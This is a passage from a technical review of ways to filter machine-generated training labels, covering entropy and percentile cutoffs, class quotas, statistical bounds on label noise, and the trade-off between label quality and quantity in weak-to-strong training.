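| Minimum lead (minimum share 0.375) | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | Accuracy on AMC |
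|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.0625 | 18.8% | 68.8% |
| 0.125 | 22.8% | 68.5% |
| 0.25 | 22.6% | 65.6% |

A larger lead seems to help on hard problems but discard correct labels on easier ones. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of four percentage points is little more than one problem. These comparisons also use true answers. A developer can copy the numbers to a new task without any labels, but would have no evidence that they suit it.

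On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the same rule helped a larger model and hurt a smaller one. The full method took Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 41.6%, while a method based on plain majority voting peaked at 14.5% before its training broke down. With Qwen2.5-3B, the full method reached 29.5% and plain voting reached 31.6%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the necessary knowledge, and that differences in rounding and notation split its correct answers into several groups. Few answers then met the cutoff, which left the model with too little to learn from. Matching equivalent answers better might fix part of this without loosening the cutoff.

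### A threshold of 0.3 that is really a percentile

Yu and colleagues describe their rule as absolute. By default, the model answers each question twice, and the question enters the training set if the answers match. If they differ, it enters only if its entropy is at most 0.3, and the model then reviews its proposed answers to settle on a label.

The paper's appendix describes the threshold of 0.3 as the share of inconsistent questions to select, starting with the lowest entropy. The reported counts agree with this. The answers matched on about 2,975 of the 18,000 questions, and adding 30% of the remaining 15,025, or about 4,508, gives the paper's total of 7,483. An entropy cutoff of 0.3 would be much stricter. It would admit none of the questions with differing answers, because two different answers always have an entropy of 0.69. Since those entropies would all tie, the ranking must use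 some other measure of entropy.

The researchers tried cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.5 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% at 0.1 to 40.3% at 0.3, then fell to 37.7% at 0.4. They attribute the drop to noisier labels. However, most of it comes from four problems, two on each of two small benchmarks with 70 problems in total, so the results do not show that 0.3 is better than nearby cutoffs.

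### When the questions or the supervisor change

Suppose unanimous labels are 90% accurate, labels from 4 + 1 splits are 70% accurate, and labels from 3 + 2 splits are 50% accurate. In an easy batch of 1,000 questions, 500 have unanimous answers. In a hard batch of the same size, 200 have unanimous answers, 200 have a 4 + 1 split, 100 have a 3 + 2 split, and the rest have more scattered answers.

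| Batch | Rule | Labels kept | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Lowest 50% | 500 | 90% |
| Easy | Unanimous only | 500 | 90% |
| Hard | Lowest 50% | 500 | 74% |
| Hard | Unanimous only | 200 | 90% |

On the hard batch, the percentile rule keeps the same number of labels but admits worse ones, while the absolute rule keeps fewer because it still requires the same level of agreement. That level of agreement doesn't guarantee the same accuracy. If hard questions also produce more repeated errors, for example, only 70% of the 200 unanimous labels that the absolute rule keeps might be correct.

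The percentile rule also has a weakness on easy questions, where most labels are correct. Keeping only half of the labels then discards many correct ones, as on HellaSwag, no matter how well the score separates correct labels from wrong ones.

*Seeing the Options* (2026) tested percentile thresholds on models that can abstain when none of the available options is right. It set each model's threshold for abstaining at a percentile of that model's scores on unlabelled requests. Compared with one fixed threshold for all the models, this reduced the variation in how often they abstained by 61% to 65%. However, a percentile computed on one dataset is an absolute cutoff when applied to another. On requests from new websites, which were harder and less often called for abstaining, the models wrongly abstained 9.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Recomputing the percentile on the new requests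 lowered the figure to 6.5%.

An absolute cutoff filters out less as the supervisor grows more confident. *CW-BASS v2* (2026) addresses this problem in models that label every pixel of an image. The earlier version's confidence cutoff could not rise above about 0.34, so nearly every pixel passed when a more confident supervisor was used. Version 2 adds a minimum cutoff that rises in proportion to average confidence. If the distribution of confidence keeps its shape as it shifts, this retains a fixed share of the pixels, much as a percentile cutoff would. *SPARSE Data, Rich Results* (2025) bases its cutoff on a percentile of the confidences in each batch. But a percentile rule also stops filtering if a model trains on its own majority answers until nearly all its entropies are zero, because nearly all the questions then tie.

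The two kinds of rule can be combined. A developer could keep at most half of the questions, and only those with an entropy below 0.69. On easy data, more than half of the questions would meet the entropy cutoff, so the percentile would set the limit. On hard data the entropy cutoff would set it, and a small training set would indicate a lack of agreement among the answers.

### Quotas for topics and classes

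A single cutoff can change the mix of topics in a dataset. Suppose 500 questions are about history and 500 about mathematics, and the supervisor's answers all agree on 400 of the history questions but only 100 of the mathematics ones. Keeping only those 500 unanimous questions makes the training set 80% history. A quota restores the balance by applying the percentile rule within each topic, which keeps 250 questions from each. However, it adds 150 mathematics questions on which the supervisor's answers disagreed and drops 150 unanimous history questions. Because the 400 unanimous history questions have the same entropy, the developer has to choose among them at random or with a second score.

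A quota for each answer class is harder to set, because the developer knows only the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor labels 80% of stories "acceptable" when only half are, keeping half of the stories under each label preserves the 80/20 mix. Keeping equal numbers under each label would make the mix 50/50, but the developer would need to know that the true classes are balanced, and many of the "acceptable" labels would still be wrong.

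Some image methods use a different cutoff for each class instead of a strict quota. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) bases each class's cutoff on the distribution of the model's confidence for that class, so classes with low confidence get lower cutoffs. *When Noise Meets Long-Tail* (2026) lowers the cutoff for classes that the model finds difficult and raises it for classes that the model predicts too often. With both adjustments, recall on rare classes (the share of their pixels that the model identified) was 86%, compared with 76% or 77% with only one. However, judging which classes a model predicts too often requires an estimate of how common each class really is, and that paper takes its estimate from labelled data.

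### Why these rules cannot certify accuracy

Every rule in this section uses the supervisor's answers and never the correct ones. It would keep the same labels whether 0% or 100% of them were correct, so a percentile, a minimum share or a quota cannot establish that the retained labels are, say, 90% accurate. Establishing that requires either an assumption, such as calibration, or a sample of true labels.

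A cutoff that helps with one supervisor can do harm with another. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) trained BERT, a small language model, to detect hate speech in one dataset, then adapted it to another without using the second dataset's true labels. It kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.85, which for two classes is the same as an entropy of at most 0.42. When BERT supplied the labels itself, its average AUROC over six pairs of datasets fell from 0.672 to 0.647. When the larger LLaMA-3-8B supplied them, it rose to 0.861. The training schedules also differed, with up to six rounds for BERT's own labels and one for LLaMA's, but the cutoff did not guarantee useful labels.

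*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) reports another failure. A small model that reads images and text answered each question seven times, and its accuracy fell after the researchers trained it on consensus answers with confidence above 0.5. They suspect that its seven lines of reasoning were so similar that the consensus mostly reflected the model's biases.

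A developer without true labels can still look for signs that a filter has failed. Shubeli and colleagues stop BERT's self-training if fewer than ten examples pass the cutoff or if all the selected examples have the same label. These checks take almost no computation, but they would not catch a large set of wrong labels that includes both classes.

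## Cutoffs set with a small sample of true labels

A developer can detect a supervisor's misconceptions by looking up a few true answers. On 30 questions with unanimous answers, the toy supervisor without misconceptions will usually have made no errors and the one with misconceptions about five, even though their entropies look the same. With a few hundred true answers, the developer can also choose a cutoff to meet a target noise rate, such as 10% wrong labels among those kept.

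The developer draws questions at random from the weakly labelled pool, obtains their true answers, and marks each weak label as right or wrong. These checked labels give an estimate of the noise at every cutoff.

### The naive search

The simplest method is to compute the error rate among the checked labels at or below each entropy cutoff, then take the loosest cutoff where that rate is no higher than the target. But the error rate in the sample differs by chance from the rate in the full pool. Suppose 12% of the labels below some cutoff are wrong and the developer has checked 100 of them. The chance of finding ten or fewer errors is about one in three, so the developer would often wrongly accept this cutoff for a 10% target. Trying many cutoffs makes the problem worse, because the method is more likely to select a loose cutoff whose checked labels happened to contain few errors.

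Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, measured the effect in a kind of system that companies use to label large datasets. The system trains a classifier on a small set of human labels and uses a second human-labelled set, the validation data, to find a confidence threshold. It accepts the classifier's labels above the threshold, then repeats the process on the remaining examples with more human labels. The researchers compared a naive search with one that added a quarter of a standard deviation to each error estimate. These are their results for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of images in 200 classes, with a target error of 10%:

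| Validation labels | Error, naive search | Share of pool labelled | Error, with margin | Share of pool labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 13.9% | 0.7% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| 6,000 | 14.2% | 17.3% | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| 8,000 | 14.0% | 36.4% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| 10,000 | 13.4% | 43.8% | 9.0% | 32.2% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the naive search missed the target even with 10,000 validation labels, probably in part because each class had its own threshold, leaving only about 50 validation labels per class. On film reviews, with two classes, the naive search met a 5% error target with only 200 validation labels. It labelled 83% of the pool with an average error of 4.8%, and adding the margin reduced the error to 2.3% and the share labelled to 68%. Setting separate entropy cutoffs for many topics would divide the validation labels as on Tiny-ImageNet, while a single cutoff for the whole pool is closer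 to the film-review case.

### A margin with a guarantee

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a margin that depends on the number of checked labels. For each cutoff, they compute

upper bound = observed noise + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of checked labels that pass the cutoff, and δ is the probability the developer accepts of the true noise exceeding the bound. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent yes/no outcomes is likely to be from its expected value. The developer then chooses the loosest cutoff whose upper bound is within the target.

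A test of the rule on chess puzzles used a learned trust score in place of entropy. With 3,000 checked labels, a noise target of 10% and δ = 0.1, the chosen threshold retained 16.1% of the pool, and the noise among the retained labels was below 10%. About 474 of the checked labels passed this threshold, which gives a margin of 4.9 percentage points, so the observed noise among them had to be about 5% or less.

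The same calculation works for entropy. Suppose the target error rate is 10%, δ is 0.05, and 3% of the checked labels at or below a cutoff are wrong. With 200 such labels, the margin is 8.7 points and the upper bound is 11.7%, so the cutoff fails. With 400, the margin is 6.1 points and the bound is 9.1%, so it passes. Only labels at or below the cutoff count towards n, so if the cutoff retains half of the pool, the developer has to check about 800 randomly chosen questions to get 400 that count.

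### Trying several cutoffs

A risk of 5% applies to one cutoff that the developer fixed before looking at the sample. Five answers per question give seven possible cutoffs. If the developer tries all seven, each with a 5% risk, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 35%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of cutoffs. In the example with 400 checked labels, the correction raises the margin to 7.9 points and the bound to 10.9%, so the cutoff fails again. At the same observed noise, the cutoff would need about 505 checked labels to pass with the correction, compared with 306 without it.

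In the chess experiment, no threshold passed once the correction was applied. Uzunoğlu and colleagues treated each of the 3,000 distinct trust scores as a possible threshold, and correcting for all of them gave a lowest upper bound of 15.1%. They report the 16.1% result without the correction and acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, although the noise in the held-out pool stayed below the target in every configuration they ran.

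They suggest restoring the full guarantee by either trying only about 100 thresholds or choosing the threshold on one part of the checked sample and computing the bound on the other. Trying 100 thresholds instead of 3,000 would not have been enough here, because it shrinks each margin by only 18% and leaves the lowest bound at 12.4% or more. Splitting the sample removes the need for a correction but leaves fewer labels for computing the bound.

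Testing cutoffs from strictest to loosest can also replace the correction. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which sets uncertainty cutoffs for language models that grade answers, loosens the cutoff only while every stricter one also passes. If the developer fixes the list of cutoffs in advance and searches it this way, the search can end on a cutoff that is too noisy only if the strictest such cutoff passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. This suits entropy because its seven possible values are known before the developer checks any labels. In the example, the 9.1% bound would hold without correction if all the stricter cutoffs also passed. The drawback is that the strictest cutoff has the fewest checked labels, and if it fails for lack of data, the search ends without a cutoff.

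*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) proves that the Bonferroni version works for any list of cutoffs fixed in advance. However, the algorithm printed in the paper tries every score in the sample as a cutoff and does not divide δ, so the proof does not cover it. *I-CALM* (2026) uses the proven version, with 101 evenly spaced cutoffs from 0 to 1.

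### A tighter bound

Hoeffding's margin is the same whether the observed noise is 3% or 50%, even though the number of errors varies much less from sample to sample when errors are rare. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for this by using the exact binomial distribution. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) explains that every checked label below a fixed cutoff has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. For each possible noise rate, the developer can compute the probability of seeing no more errors than the sample contains. The upper bound is the noise rate at which that probability falls to δ.

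With 3% observed noise and δ = 0.05, the two methods give these upper bounds:

| Checked labels below the cutoff | Errors | Hoeffding, one cutoff | Hoeffding, seven cutoffs | Exact, one cutoff | Exact, seven cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 11.7% | 14.1% | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| 400 | 12 | 9.1% | 10.9% | 4.8% | 5.8% |

With the exact bound, 200 checked labels are enough for a 10% target, even after correcting for seven cutoffs. The difference from Hoeffding's bound is largest when the sample contains no errors. Meeting the target then takes 29 checked labels with the exact bound and 150 with Hoeffding's. The exact bound would also have allowed the chess threshold. At most 24 of the roughly 474 checked labels that passed that threshold could have been wrong, and with 24 errors the exact bound stays below 10% even after correcting for 100 thresholds.

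Exact bounds are easy to compute, and researchers used them for image classifiers long before they used them for language models. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses such a bound to search for a confidence threshold, and *Learn then Test* (2021) uses one to control the error of a classifier that can abstain.

Sometimes no cutoff meets the target error rate, however many labels the developer checks. If a supervisor repeats the same mistakes so consistently that 17% of its unanimous labels are wrong, even the strictest entropy cutoff leaves an error rate above a 10% target. Dong and Shinnou's method then reports that the target is unattainable. A percentile rule that keeps the lower-entropy half of the data would give no warning.

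### Controlling the average noise

The bounds so far keep the noise under the target with high probability by discarding more labels than the target requires. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, keep more labels by controlling only the average noise over many repetitions of the procedure.

Their method compares each weak label with the supervisor's known errors. Suppose the developer has checked 1,000 questions and found 200 wrong labels, and another 10,000 questions remain in the pool. The pool should then contain about 2,000 wrong labels. The method works as follows:

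1. For each label in the pool, find the share of the known errors that have lower entropy. If 40 of the 200 do, the share is 0.2. This is the label's p-value, and a small one means that few errors look as certain as this label.
2. Estimate how many wrong labels the pool contains at or below that entropy. Here it is 0.2 × 2,000, or 400.
3. Divide by the number of labels in the pool at or below that entropy. If there are 4,000, the estimated noise is 10%.
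4. Retain the largest set of labels whose estimated noise is within the target.

This is close to a naive search, but the formula counts one extra error to allow for the limited sample and breaks ties at random. The tie-breaking matters when entropy is computed from five answers, because the method may keep only some of the questions that share an entropy value. If the checked questions and the pool come from the same source, the expected share of wrong labels among those kept is provably at most the target.

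They compared the method with the 2017 search for a threshold, using 1,000 checked questions, a target of 10% and the probability of the model's chosen option as the score. These are averages over 1,000 repetitions on MMLU and on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions:

| Questions and model | Noise before filtering | Retained by the 2017 method | Noise | Retained by the new method | Noise |
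|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 8.5% | 3.7% | 21.1% | 9.9% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.9% | 31.3% | 6.6% | 40.7% | 9.9% |
| MMLU, Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 64.7% | 7.6% | 72.4% | 10.0% |

The new method retains more labels because it allows almost as much noise as the limit permits. But it controls the average noise across runs, which gives limited protection in a single run, and a developer normally sets the cutoff only once. For Qwen3-32B on MMLU, the noise exceeded 10% in 48% of the repetitions, though it was no more than 11.4% in nine out of ten. With only 100 checked questions, it was no more than 13.9% in nine out of ten. The method therefore suits a developer who can tolerate a small overshoot, but one with a strict limit needs an upper bound on the noise.

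Huang and colleagues also tried a score based on agreement (one minus the majority share) on difficult mathematics problems. With a target of 2.5%, they retained 95% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's correct labels, compared with 27% when they used a score based on token probabilities. The agreement score probably explains only part of this improvement, because taking the majority answer had already reduced the noise in the unfiltered labels from 8.9% to 6.2%.

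A developer who can send the rejected questions to experts can also use the method in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), which limits the error of the whole dataset, including the expert labels. If experts correctly label half of the questions, 20% of the model's labels for the other half can be wrong and the dataset will still meet a 10% error target. In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons on images, this approach left 18.5% of the accepted model labels wrong. That may be acceptable if the student trains on both kinds of label, but not if it trains only on the model's.

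### How many answers to check

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that the number of validation labels required grows in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the amount by which the true error may exceed the estimate, so halving ε requires four times as many labels. They also show that threshold-based labelling cannot do much better than this. If the validation set is too small, the true error has at least a one in four chance of exceeding the estimate by more than ε.

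Fewer labels need checking when the retained labels are very clean. If the sample contains no errors, the exact bound needs 29 checked labels for a target error rate of 10% and 299 for a target of 1%. Hoeffding's bound needs 150 and about 15,000 for the same targets.

Checking more labels cannot compensate for a score that doesn't separate correct labels from wrong ones. Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pearls from Pebbles*, trained an image classifier that was 55% accurate and aimed for labels with at most 5% error. A threshold on the classifier's own probabilities accepted only 2.9% of the pool, and 10% of those labels were wrong. They then used 500 of their 1,000 validation labels to train a better confidence score and the other 500 to set the threshold. The new score and threshold accepted 50% of the pool with 3.4% error. They kept the two halves separate because a score tends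 to look better on the data used to train it.

The checked answers can also be used as training data, which makes it harder to judge whether a filter is worth its cost. In an experiment on artificial data, Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on 2,000 true labels and used another 2,000 to decide which machine labels to keep. Adding the kept labels to the training set raised accuracy from 64.9% to 69.6% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, but only from 59.8% to 60.1% for one based on decision trees. The baseline classifiers were not trained on the second 2,000 true labels, although a developer who had paid for those labels could have trained on them. A fairer test would have included them in the training set both with and without the machine labels.

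### When the checked sample misleads

All of these guarantees assume that the checked questions resemble the pool, which holds if the developer draws them at random from it and checks every one drawn. Skipping questions that take too long to verify would leave an easier sample and make the noise estimate too low. The supervisor, the prompts, the temperature and the number of answers per question also have to stay the same.

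A cutoff can still work fairly well when the labeled sample differs moderately from the data being filtered. Huang and colleagues set a cutoff for an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then applied it to photographs with altered brightness. At the most severe setting, the classifier's accuracy fell from 73% to 53%, but the noise among the retained labels was only 11.8%, against a target of 10%. A different kind of shift could raise the noise further, and the theory gives no limit on how far.

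Even with a representative sample, the guarantee covers only the retained set as a whole. Huang and colleagues looked at three MMLU subjects separately and found that the noise on machine learning questions was above the target, although the overall noise was not. Setting a separate cutoff for each subject fixed this, but it requires a sample of true labels for every subject.

The answers treated as true must also be correct. If the people who check the labels share a misconception with the supervisor, they will mark its wrong answers as correct, and the upper bound will be too low. This is most likely for the repeated errors that filtering by entropy already misses. For hand-written labelling rules, *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) computes a range for the accuracy of a group of labels from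 estimates of the rules' error rates. That method still needs a source for those estimates.

For tasks beyond human ability, people may be unable to supply true answers. A developer could instead set the cutoff by checking easier questions of the same kind, but that sample would not resemble the harder questions being filtered. High agreement usually means a correct answer on school-level questions, so a cutoff set on them would have let through most of gpt-4.1's high-agreement errors on the graduate-level science questions described earlier.

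## How much data is worth giving up for cleaner labels

A stricter cutoff gives the student cleaner labels but fewer of them, so the cutoff with the highest label accuracy may not produce the best student. The best cutoff depends on how much a smaller training set reduces the student's performance.

### A bound on the student's error

Lang and colleagues prove a bound that contains both label accuracy and the amount of data. It applies to yes/no labels and to a student that picks, from a fixed set of candidate rules, the one that best fits the weak labels. Let α be the share of "yes" labels that are wrong and γ the share of "no" labels that are wrong. With high probability, the student's error exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than an amount roughly proportional to

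1/(1 − α − γ) × √(d / (nq))

Here n is the number of weak labels, q is the share of them that give the rarer answer, and d grows with the flexibility of the candidate rules. A filter that works lowers α and γ, which shrinks the first factor, but it also lowers n, which enlarges the second. A filter can also raise the bound by lowering q. If it leaves 5,000 labels of which 10% are "yes", the bound is more than twice as large as for 5,000 evenly split labels with the same α and γ.

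As with randomly flipped labels, the first factor grows with noise because wrong labels shrink the observed differences between candidate rules, so it takes more labels to tell them apart.

The proof assumes that, among examples with the same true answer, label errors are unrelated to the features the student uses. Lang and colleagues have in mind chest X-rays labelled by applying rules to the radiologist's notes, while the student receives only the image. An error caused by misinterpreting a note is then effectively random for the student. They call the assumption very restrictive, and it fails in most weak-to-strong experiments because the supervisor and student receive the same question, so the student can learn to associate certain phrases with the supervisor's errors.

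The bound also requires the filter to evaluate each example independently of the others. An absolute entropy cutoff fixed in advance does this, but a percentile cutoff depends on all the other examples. Lang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the filter on half of the data and training the student on the other half.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose that the two answers are equally common and that both kinds of label have the same noise rate η. The bound is then proportional to 1/((1 − 2η)√n), whereas for clean labels it is proportional to 1/√n. Setting the two equal gives the number of clean labels that would do the same job:

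effective number = n(1 − 2η)²

This is the factor that appeared earlier in the amount of data needed to learn from randomly flipped labels. If C labels are correct and W are wrong, the same number can be written as (C − W)²/(C + W). It is zero when half the labels are wrong, because each wrong label cancels a correct one.

Take 10,000 labels that are 70% accurate, with an entropy score that ranks them fairly well:

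| Labels kept | Label accuracy | 1 − 2η | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 70% | 0.40 | 1,600 |
| Best half | 85% | 0.70 | 2,450 |
| Best tenth | 97% | 0.94 | about 880 |

Discarding half of the labels leaves a set that is 53% more useful than the full one, because the discarded labels are only 55% accurate and add a lot of random variation but very little information. Keeping only the best tenth discards too much data, even though nearly all of those labels are correct.

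A developer who loosens the cutoff one step at a time can also use the formula to decide when to stop. Adding a small group of labels raises the effective number only if the group's accuracy is above the midpoint between 50% and the accuracy of the labels already kept. If those are 90% accurate, the next group has to be more than 70% accurate.

When the labels are good to begin with, a strict filter cannot pay. The most that half of the labels can be worth is n/2, if every one of them is correct. All of them together are worth n(1 − 2η)², which is more than n/2 once 1 − 2η exceeds 0.71. That happens at an accuracy of about 85%. Above it, discarding half of the data loses more than it gains, however well the score ranks the labels. The same calculation gives the accuracy that the retained labels need just to break even:

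| Accuracy of all labels | If 90% are kept | If half are kept | If a tenth are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 64% | 82% |
| 70% | 71% | 78% | impossible |
| 80% | 82% | 92% | impossible |
| 90% | 92% | impossible | impossible |

### Tests of the rule

With more than two possible answers, we can measure a label's worth by its mutual information with the true answer, which is how much the label reduces uncertainty about that answer. *Who Said What* (2017) does this for images of the ten handwritten digits. A label that is correct 20% of the time and otherwise a random wrong digit carries 0.044 nats, compared with 2.3 for a label that is always correct. So 60,000 of these noisy labels should be worth about 1,148 clean ones, and in the experiment about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results.

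For yes/no questions, mutual information gives lower values than the squared rule (about 1,190, 1,950 and 810 for the three rows of the first table) but ranks the cutoffs in the same order. With mutual information, discarding half the labels can help until their accuracy before filtering reaches 89%, compared with 85% under the squared rule.

If a developer mixes r random yes/no labels with each correct one, the effective number of labels is the number of correct labels divided by 1 + r, so the number of correct labels needed should grow linearly with r. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that it grew slightly faster than that in experiments with image classifiers.

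In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a simple classifier on 500 pairs of chatbot replies, each with a human label for which reply was better, and used it to label 50,000 more pairs. On one dataset, its labels matched the original ones 57% to 62% of the time, so by the squared rule the 50,000 are worth between 980 and 2,880 original labels. They then trained five models on the classifier's labels and compared them with the same models trained on original labels. A judge model preferred the version trained on the classifier's labels for four of the five models when the other version had 1,000 original labels, and for none when it had 2,500.

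The fit is good but may be partly luck. Two annotators agree on only about 63% of these pairs, so the original labels are noisy and the classifier's true accuracy is uncertain. The training method also matters, and the comparison used DPO, which was the least robust to noise of the four methods tested. With another method, IPO, the largest model did better when trained on the classifier's labels than on all 50,000 original ones.

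### Errors that do not average out

All of these calculations treat label errors as random. Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, measured how wrong this assumption can be. They had BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text, label 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not. Its labels were 72.8% accurate. They trained a small image classifier on these labels plus ten expert labels, then repeated the experiment with true labels randomly flipped to match BiomedCLIP's error rate.

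| Training labels | Student's AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 expert labels and 50,000 from BiomedCLIP | 0.844 |
| 10 expert labels and 50,000 with random errors | 0.946 |
| 50 expert labels | 0.832 |
| 100 expert labels | 0.868 |
| 1,000 expert labels | 0.936 |
| 5,000 expert labels | 0.970 |

By the squared rule, 50,000 labels of this accuracy should be worth about 10,400 clean ones. They were actually worth between 1,000 and 5,000 when the errors were random, and fewer than 100 when the errors were BiomedCLIP's own. A larger student model did not help. Across six students with 8 to 89 million parameters, the best AUROC with few expert labels stayed between 0.841 and 0.865, close to BiomedCLIP's 0.84.

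Random errors can do more harm than a model's own errors. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, most of them rare, the students did slightly better with BiomedCLIP's labels than with labels flipped at random at the same rate. When a finding is present in 2% of images and 28% of the labels are flipped at random, nearly all the "present" labels are false.

When the supervisor makes systematic errors, extra labels that repeat the same mistakes add very little, so discarding them does less harm than the rule implies. But the gain from filtering depends on which errors it removes, and an entropy filter leaves these repeated errors in place.

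### Students that need few labels

A pretrained student can need less data than the rule suggests, because the labels mostly draw out knowledge it already has. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) fine-tuned three models on yes/no versions of MMLU questions. Between 256 and 1,024 true labels were enough to draw out most of what Llama-3-70B knew, but were not reliably enough for the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Mallen and Belrose treat the trend as weak evidence, because the three models differ in more than size and OpenAI's service may have its own optimisations.

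*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) found a similar pattern in BERT, a much older model. BERT was trained on 2,000 to 24,000 sentences labelled for sentiment, always for 15,000 updates, so smaller sets were repeated more often. It gained only modestly from more distinct examples, while a model that reads text as images gained more.

Under the squared rule, quadrupling the number of labels always halves the bound on the student's excess error. But if a student's accuracy levels off after 1,000 good labels, cutting a set from 10,000 to 5,000 barely lowers it, and the 85% limit no longer applies. Removing random errors also helps such a student little, because it already has enough labels to average them out. Filtering helps it mainly by removing systematic errors that happen to have high entropy.

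### Gains on weak-supervision benchmarks

Lang and colleagues ran the largest of these tests of whether a student does better when trained on a selected subset. They used seven text-classification datasets labelled by hand-written rules, five label models for combining the rules, and two pretrained students, BERT and RoBERTa, making 70 combinations. They selected examples using the cut statistic instead of entropy. The cut statistic favours examples whose weak label matches those of similar examples. For each combination, they tried keeping 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the labels, and chose the fraction that did best on a validation set with true labels.

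The selected subset gave a better student in 61 of the 70 combinations, with an average gain of 3.65 points. The largest gains were on SemEval, where the task is to identify how two things in a sentence are related. BERT's accuracy on it rose from 72.0% to 91.1% with one label model. The changes on news topics were small, from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of 1.7.

The comparison is biased towards selection because keeping all the data was one of the options, so selection could lose only when the wrong fraction was chosen on the validation set. A developer without true labels couldn't tune the fraction this way and would need a default. The best default was to keep 60% of the data, which gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

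A small validation set worked nearly as well as a large one for choosing how much data to keep. With majority-vote labels, using the full validation sets, which averaged more than 2,000 examples, raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across the 14 combinations of dataset and student, and helped in 12 of them. Using only 100 randomly chosen examples raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points but helped in only 10.

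These gains may not carry over to filtering by entropy. On a set of Yelp reviews, the cut statistic picked more accurate subsets than entropy for all five label models, and Lang and colleagues used only the cut statistic when they trained the students.

### Students trained on low-entropy answers

Guo and Yang did train students on labels filtered by entropy, with the cutoff at the median. Each retained question comes in several versions, so the filtered set can be larger than the original one. For a fair comparison they drew a random sample from it with as many examples as the unfiltered student had. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent, without and with filtering, at this matched size:

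| Supervisor and student | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B | 81.2 → 80.0 | 44.4 → 44.6 | 67.2 → 81.3 | 6.2 → 6.5 |
| Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B | 84.2 → 84.8 | 50.9 → 50.9 | 73.4 → 81.6 | 5.9 → 7.2 |
| Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B | 78.6 → 84.1 | 44.8 → 47.1 | 60.5 → 80.4 | 7.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B | 86.6 → 87.4 | 58.8 → 59.4 | 66.9 → 82.9 | 9.2 → 9.6 |

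Filtering raised the PGR in 14 of the 16 cells, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in one. For the Llama3-8B student with the Llama2-7B supervisor, the PGR rose from −0.17 to 0.44 on HellaSwag and from −2.44 to 0.19 on ETHICS. It fell from 0.21 to −0.01 for Llama2-13B on HellaSwag. With the Mistral-7B supervisor on GSM8K, the PGR improved only from −2.43 to −2.05, so the student was still worse than its supervisor.

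The gains average nearly 15 points on ETHICS but only 1.4 on HellaSwag, 0.8 on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K. Many of the smaller gains mean little on their own. For example, the rise from 6.2% to 6.5% on GSM8K is about four of the 1,319 test problems. Fourteen wins in 16 comparisons would still be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but 12 of them rely on the same supervisor.

The calculations above do not predict this pattern. A four-option label that is 80% accurate carries 48% as much mutual information as a clean one, so on HellaSwag, keeping half the labels would barely break even, even if all of them were correct. An MMLU label that is 40% accurate carries only 4%, which leaves much more room for improvement, yet the average gain on MMLU was smaller.

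The ETHICS results also need a different explanation. All four unfiltered students scored 6 to 23 points below their own supervisors. A student that copied all of Llama2-7B's answers, including the mistakes, would have scored 79%, but the unfiltered Llama3-8B student scored 60.5%. Wrong labels alone do not easily explain that gap, so something else probably went wrong in training, and filtering may not have been what fixed it.

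One possible explanation is the variation in the prompts, which only the filtered students saw. Guo and Yang did not train a student on varied prompts without filtering, which would have separated the effect of the prompts from the effect of filtering. The closest comparison is their other method, which also uses varied prompts but keeps every question and gives more weight to common answers. At matched size, it produced about half of the average gain on ETHICS.

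Even with the number of examples matched, the filtered students saw roughly half as many distinct questions, often in more than one version. Their wins therefore suggest that giving up half of the questions did little harm.

When Guo and Yang trained on every version of the retained questions instead of a sample, filtering again won in 14 cells, tied in one and lost in one, though the tie and the loss were not in the same cells as before. On MMLU, the larger training set raised Llama2-13B from 44.6% to 50.0% and lowered Mistral-7B from 50.9% to 45.8%. The results have no error bars, and five-point swings in opposite directions suggest that a difference of a point or two could easily be noise.

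### Equal numbers of labels

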